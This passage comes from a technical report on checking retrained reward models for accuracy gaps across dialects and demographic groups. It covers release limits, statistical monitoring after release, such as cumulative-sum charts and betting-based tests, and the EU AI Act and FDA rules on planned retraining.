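Mire and colleagues' design applies directly to dialect. The developer translates the frozen pairs into the dialect, scores the original and translated pairs with both the old and the retrained model, and checks whether translation lowers accuracy more for the retrained model. Speakers of the dialect should label some of the pairs, since the original labels may not reflect their preferences.

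*The Dialect Tax* shows that testing isolated word fragments can be misleading. Reward models tended to score fragments found only in the dialect texts higher than fragments found only in standard English. But in full reasoning problems, standard English scored higher on algorithm tasks, by 0.43 on average, while African American English scored higher on planning, by 0.14. The developer should therefore test complete texts, not just a list of dialect words, and report each task separately because opposite gaps can cancel out. The full-text test also changed only the question, so, as with any marker in a prompt, the developer should check the margin between two fixed answers instead of the raw score.

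*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* provides two useful measures for group markers. The first puts different markers on two copies of the same answer and counts how often each copy scores higher. With a fair model, each copy would score higher half the time, but a reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit scored the copy beginning "I am a woman" higher than the one beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time.

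The other measure adds markers to a better and a worse answer and records the change in accuracy. For the same model, the results were:

| Marker on the better answer | Marker on the worse answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am a man" | "I am a man" | −0.4 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a woman" | −0.1 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +5.8 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | −9.2 |
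| None | "I am a woman" | −18.0 |

Adding the same marker to both answers would have missed almost all of the bias. These sentences are unnatural in a chatbot's answer, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. But comparing versions with this test takes few resources and no new labels.

### What RewardBench 2 covers

Developers often also report a score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

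The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread of scores among the correct ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would push a policy towards less varied answers, even though both are correct.

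RewardBench 2 has no category for dialects or demographic groups. Malik and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers partly because preferences are subjective. This choice makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many of the questions on which groups disagree. Because the benchmark is fixed, it also can't show whether a model has kept up with current users. A model's overall score can fall only slightly even when its preferences change a lot, as Puri and Prakash found.

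Across 113 reward models, the score correlated strongly (0.87) with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. It was much less informative about policy training. In experiments with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they shared a base model and training prompts with the policy. If either differed, even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy.

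*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the most accurate reward model didn't necessarily produce the best policy. A reward model that gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores provides little to learn from, even if it ranks them correctly. The best reward model also varied with the starting policy, so a developer can't rely on accuracy tests alone to predict how well a new version will train a policy.

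### Setting the release rules

A developer should write down the limits before seeing any results, so that it is harder to discount an unwelcome finding in the way OpenAI discounted testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. Zang and colleagues say their tolerance has no universal default and users should set it for their own circumstances. In their policy experiment, they set it to the largest effect among the models whose falls weren't significant. That may be acceptable in research, but a developer who chose a limit after seeing the results could choose one that let its preferred version pass.

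If the limit on lost accuracy is worded as "no group may have a statistically significant loss", it is more likely to miss a loss in a group with little data. Suppose two groups each appear to lose 2 points, and 10% of verdicts change in each. With 2,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. With 100 pairs, it runs from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 8.2. The rule would block the release if the group had 2,000 pairs but not if it had 100, even though the loss could then be as large as 8 points.

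A better rule requires the confidence interval to exclude any loss of accuracy larger than, say, 4 points. The large group then passes, and the small group needs more data. If a group's true accuracy hasn't changed, about 490 pairs give it an 80% chance of passing. If a group can't supply that many, the developer can combine pairs from several recent rounds or pay for more labels. The developer can also hold back the new version, but if the old one is already failing on the group's current questions, those failures will continue.

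A limit on each update can still allow a large loss over time. A version that loses 1 point at each of twelve updates ends up 12 points lower, even though no single step comes close to 4. Each candidate should therefore also meet the limit against a reference version from, for example, a year earlier. A set of rules might look like this, although no published standard supports these exact numbers:

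| Check | Example of a limit |
| --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy on the fresh set | No lower than the old version's |
| Each group's accuracy on each test set | The interval excludes a loss of more than 4 points, against both the last version and the reference version |
| Accuracy on reworded and dialect pairs | At most 2 points below the old version's |
| Identical answers with different group markers | Each marker wins 45 to 55% of comparisons |
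| Trial policy, judged by each group | The interval excludes a win rate below 45% against a policy trained on the old version |

The developer needs the trial policy because the tests of the reward model use responses from existing policies, and the next policy can exploit reward model errors that those responses don't reveal. The developer trains two policies briefly from the same starting point, one with each version of the reward model, and compares them at the same KL divergence from that starting point, so that a change in the scale of the scores doesn't determine the result. Shortening the real training run is safer than substituting a smaller, unrelated model, because the outcome depended heavily on the starting policy in the experiments above. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance.

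Members of each group then compare the two policies' answers without knowing which is which. Distinguishing a 45% win rate from an even split takes about 780 comparisons per group. Counting how often each style appears takes less human effort, because a classifier could do it. In the earlier example, a change in the mix of annotators cut a minority's preferred style from 11% of responses to 8% without affecting accuracy. About 1,500 responses from each policy would be enough to detect that drop.

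A trial run can also reveal a gap that the average hides. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall while widening the differences in quality between demographic groups. To measure such differences, it takes two prompts that differ only in a group marker, $x$ and $x'$, and compares the policy's answers to both under the same prompt:

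$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\tau(y'))\big].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are answers to $x$ and $x'$, and $\tau$ replaces the group words in $y'$ with those that fit $x$. Every score uses the prompt $x$, so the prompt's constant cancels. Some differences are appropriate, such as when a medical question depends on the patient's sex, so the paper labels each pair of prompts by whether the marker should affect the answer.

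This comparison still relies on the reward model's own scores, so it can't detect a bias that makes worse answers score as well as better ones. Human labels on the trial policy's responses can reveal such a bias. They also let the developer measure the new reward model's accuracy for each group on the kind of text it encourages, while stopping the full training run would still waste little time or compute.

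## Monitoring after release and legal duties

A trial run covers a sample of users for a short time. After release, people ask the deployed model questions that the tests didn't include, and some grow tired of its style or stop using it. The developer learns about this mostly from users' behaviour, which is hard to interpret because the people the model serves worst often leave the least evidence.

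### What a developer can observe

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | Answers that people liked or disliked | People who never rate, and harm that feels pleasant at the time |
| Repeated requests | A first answer that may have failed | People who give up instead of asking again |
| Abandoned sessions | People who may have given up | The difference between giving up and getting a good answer at once |
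| Complaints | Serious failures, in the user's own words | People who don't know that others get better answers |
| Newly labelled samples | The quality of randomly chosen answers | People who have left |

Some groups may rate answers more often than others. If group B accounts for 10% of conversations and rates them a fifth as often as group A, only about 2% of the ratings come from B, so the average would hardly move if B's ratings fell sharply. Reporting each group's ratings separately solves that problem, but it still leaves out people who never rate answers. In the nine-week software assistant study described earlier, at least two-thirds of users rated nothing.

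Departures can make satisfaction appear to rise when no answer has improved. If 600 of a group's 1,000 members are satisfied and half of the other 400 leave, satisfaction among those who remain rises from 60% to 75%. A developer can avoid this mistake by choosing a random sample of each group's users on release day, following everyone in it, and paying some of those who leave to answer a survey. People also leave for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a school term, so it helps to keep some randomly chosen users on the previous version and compare departures from the two versions over the same weeks.

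Repeated requests and abandoned sessions provide data on people who never rate answers, but they can mean different things in different groups. If 70% of group A's repeated requests follow a bad answer and only 40% of group B's do, A gets bad answers more often even when both groups repeat requests at the same rate. Reading a sample of repeated requests from each group would show the difference.

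These signals concern the policy's answers, so they can't measure the reward model's group accuracy gap. For that, the developer needs a fresh test set for each group. It is better to choose the prompts by sampling people first and then one prompt from each, because otherwise someone with 50 conversations counts 50 times as much as someone with one. Inviting former users to label some pairs would partly make up for their absence.

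### Checking the gap every week

If nothing has changed, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the developer runs it once, on a sample whose size was fixed in advance. Repeating the test as labels accumulate raises the probability of at least one false alarm to about 14% after five equally spaced checks, 19% after ten and 32% after 50. The probability approaches 100% if the checks never stop. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals are also invalid if the data determine when to stop.

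A cumulative-sum chart is designed for repeated checks. It adds up how far the weekly results exceed what the developer expected:

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+g_t-g_0-k\big).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gap measured in week $t$, $g_0$ is the gap at release, and $k$ is an allowance for noise. The developer investigates when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$.

For example, suppose a reward model is 75% accurate for group A and 70% for group B at release, so $g_0$ is 5 points. Each week the developer labels 200 new pairs from each group, which gives the measured gap a standard error of about 4.5 points. Common choices are half a standard error for $k$ (2.25 points) and four standard errors for $h$ (18 points). The weekly results might look like this:

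| Week | Measured gap (points) | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 13 | 11 |
| 7 | 9 | 12.75 |
| 8 | 12 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 20.25 (alarm) |

No single week's gap reaches the nearly 14 points needed to differ significantly from 5. The chart raises an alarm because the excess persists. If the gap never changes, the chart gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years on average. If the gap widens by 4.5 points, the chart detects the change in about eight weeks.

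Changes take longer to detect in small groups. With 50 pairs a week from each group, detecting the same change takes about 23 weeks, even with a chart retuned for the noisier data. The chart also depends on an accurate starting value. If the real gap at release was 7.25 points instead of 5, the chart would raise an alarm after about 27 weeks on average, even if the gap had not changed since release.

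### Tests that stay valid at every check

Always-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer checks the results. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) develops such tests for group fairness in classification and regression models. The idea can easily be applied to reward models, though the paper doesn't test them.

In the same example, the developer starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the gap exceeds 5 points. Each bet uses one random pair from each group. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the reward model is right for A and wrong for B, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The average of $d_i$ is the accuracy gap. After $n$ bets, the capital is

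$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda(d_i-0.05)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda=0.12$, the capital grows by 11.4% when the model is right only for A, shrinks by 12.6% when it is right only for B, and shrinks by 0.6% otherwise.

If the gap is 5 points or less, the expected capital never grows. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the capital ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even with a check after every label.

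If the gap has widened to 10 points, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 1,000 bets, or five weeks. Doubling the bet size $\lambda$ would remove nearly all the growth. The developer doesn't know the best size in advance but can adjust it using earlier results.

This test is slow to detect a new gap after a long quiet period. After a year at exactly 5 points, the capital would be so small that a 10-point gap would take about another year to trigger an alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors credit models, uses restarts to detect later changes. If a developer starts a new test each quarter, the 5% limit applies to each test rather than to the whole period.

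Average gaps can hide differences between topics. *GAAVI* (2026) offers sequential tests for whether an average outcome depends on other variables, which could detect a gap that reverses from one topic to another. Their guarantees are asymptotic, so they are only approximate when data are limited.

A valid alarm concerns only the data collected so far, and users may ask about different things next month. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) shows that, without assumptions about how the environment changes, a monitor can estimate fairness over a finite sequence of outcomes but not over an infinite one.

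### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

All of this assumes that developers know which groups people belong to, which they often don't. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, attribute this to legal restrictions, privacy standards and companies' fear of bad publicity.

The simplest solution is a voluntary panel of users who report their own attributes and agree to label pairs of responses or have their conversations studied. Fabris and colleagues consider self-reported attributes preferable to inferred ones, since assigning someone an identity can cause harm. But volunteers may be happier with the product or more trusting than other members of their group, and a larger panel doesn't remove that bias. The panel also collects sensitive data, which a trusted third party could hold or participants could share in encrypted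 form.

Alternatively, a classifier can infer each person's group from clues such as location or writing style. This covers everyone, including people who never agreed to be classified, and the classifier's mistakes affect the measured gap between groups.

In a hypothetical example, a reward model is 80% accurate for group A and 60% accurate for group B, which makes up 10% of users. The classifier that infers users' groups correctly identifies 80% of B's members but wrongly assigns 10% of A's members to B. More than half of the people it places in B belong to A. The measured accuracies are 79.5% for A and 70.6% for B, a gap of about 9 points when the true gap is 20.

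If B's share of users rises to 20%, the measured gap grows to about 12 points because a smaller share of the users inferred to be in B are actually members of A. The real gap is still 20 points. A cumulative-sum chart could therefore raise an alarm even though the reward model treats both groups exactly as before.

Inferring group membership can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a reward model is 50% accurate for people who write in a certain dialect and 75% accurate for everyone else, and 40% of B's members write in that dialect. B's accuracy is then 65%, and the real gap is 10 points. A classifier that assigns only dialect writers to B would report a gap of 25 points. Fabris and colleagues cite an argument by Chen and others (2019) that assigning each person firmly to one group tends to exaggerate disparities. Weighting each person by the probability of belonging to the group reduces this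 problem if the probabilities are well calibrated.

Quantification estimates how many members of a group are in a sample without needing to identify them correctly. One common method corrects the share that a classifier assigns to the group:

$$\hat p=\frac{\tilde p-f}{s-f},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the share assigned to B, $s$ is the share of B's members that the classifier recognises, and $f$ is the share of A's members that it wrongly assigns to B.

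In the first example, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.1. The classifier assigns 15.4% of the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly to B, and 22.7% of the pairs it ranks wrongly. The formula corrects these shares to 7.7% and 18.2%. Since the reward model ranks 78% of all pairs correctly, its accuracy for B is

$$\frac{0.077\times0.78}{0.077\times0.78+0.182\times0.22}\approx 60\%,$$

which is the true figure. The correction still works when B's share of users changes, but it increases the sampling error, and it fails if the classifier's error rates differ between correctly and wrongly ranked pairs. They do differ in the dialect example.

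Fabris and colleagues report that quantification methods measured demographic parity better than earlier approaches in five sets of experiments, including some where the data changed. They also found two methods that estimated disparities precisely but predicted individuals' groups poorly, which reduces the privacy risk. However, some people must still disclose their group to provide training data. The experiments tested classifiers, so it is an inference that quantification could also measure a reward model's accuracy gap.

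### Responding to an alarm

The developer should first check whether the measurement changed. A new labelling guide, a new sampling rule or an updated group classifier could trigger an alarm. If none of these explains the alarm, people from the affected group can label a new random sample without knowing which version wrote which response. Relabelling only the conversations that triggered the alarm would be misleading, because chance probably made some of them look unusually bad.

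The next step is to check whether the group is asking different questions. Suppose the reward model is 54% accurate on B's legal questions and 74% accurate on its other questions. If legal questions rise from 20% to 40% of B's total, accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, although the model is no worse at either kind of question. An older version would probably have the same weakness, so the remedy is to collect more labels on B's legal questions rather than roll the model back.

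If accuracy has fallen within individual topics, the developer can score the same responses with each reward signal to see which one gives high scores to answers that people reject. The developer can then retrain without a suspect signal or batch of labels to test whether it caused the problem. Breaking results down by product setting can also help, as it did when OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to one personality.

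Restoring an old reward model doesn't change a policy that has already trained on the new one. The developer must also roll back the policy and any instructions or filters that changed at the same time. This means the developer needs to save the reward model, policy, instructions and filters together for each release, with a record of the data and the weight of each reward signal. The developer should also mark labels and ratings collected while the fault was present, because they may carry it into the next version.

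Rolling back a reward model can hurt people whom the new version serves better. Unless the harm is urgent, the developer should compare both versions on current samples from every group before rolling back. If the old version is better for one group but worse for another, the developer may be able to restore it only for the affected topics while retraining continues.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

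Most of the relevant duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for sensitive purposes such as employment or education (Annex III). The main provision on feedback loops is *Article 15* in the European Commission's online text. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article also requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups.

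*Article 72* in the Commission's text requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

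The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the high-risk rules. In December 2026, the position is as follows:

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback loops (Article 15) | Applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Not named in the postponement, so formally in application since 2 August 2026 |
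| Reassessment after major changes (Article 43) | Also not named in the postponement |
| Sensitive data for bias checks (Article 4a) | In force |

Article 72 seems to have little practical effect yet. Providers must check compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have the same delay. Systems on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act doesn't specify whether retraining a reward model counts as a significant design change.

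Article 4a is relevant to missing demographic data because it lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It specifically mentions outputs that influence future inputs. The permission also covers systems that aren't high-risk, but the article doesn't require their providers to look for bias.

The conditions would restrict long-term monitoring. The provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the purpose. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Other parties are not allowed to access the data, which could complicate the use of a trusted third party.

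### When a reward model would be covered

The high-risk rules concern what a system is for, not how its developer trained it. A reward model that helps to train a general chatbot is therefore probably not itself a high-risk system. The developer of the chatbot's underlying model may have separate duties because it is a general-purpose model, but that status doesn't bring the model under Article 15's rule on feedback loops.

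A company that used the chatbot to rank job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. If the company kept retraining the system on recruiters' choices, the resulting feedback loop would be a clear concern under Article 15. A reward model that scored applicants' written answers directly would itself be part of the high-risk system.

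The rules are less clear for other uses, such as CERRE's example of staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs but still rank the candidates themselves. They are also unclear about A/B tests of new versions. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Discrimination law is separate from these rules. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in AI*, explain that EU law can treat a neutral practice as indirect discrimination if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A difference in reward scores isn't enough to establish indirect discrimination, which depends on how the finished system affects people in areas the law covers, such as work or access to services.

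### Retraining under a plan made in advance

A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, *Article 43* in the Commission's text exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A reward model retrained offline each month may not "continue to learn" in this sense, since *Recital 128* describes systems that adapt automatically. But CERRE notes that the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the first assessment didn't foresee, so a planned retraining might be exempt anyway.

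CERRE lists training on new human feedback among the changes that could alter a system's risks, and gives uneven accuracy across subgroups as an example of how retraining could affect compliance. It also describes a hospital where a planned update to one system makes another less reliable, because the second uses the first's scores. A policy is similarly trained on its reward model's scores, so a plan to test only the reward model could miss harm to the policy.

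The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, explains how manufacturers can seek approval in advance for future changes. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan as part of the original application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

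The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device, while providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves under Article 43, so they would also judge their own plans for change. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects how many later changes need a new one.

Both arrangements could apply to a medical chatbot that counts as a regulated device, but not to an ordinary chatbot. The medical chatbot's plan might allow monthly retraining on new labels from doctors, with set tests and limits for each group of patients. Adding a reward signal based on patients' thumbs-up ratings would probably fall outside that plan, and the developer might then need a new application in the US and a new conformity assessment in the EU.
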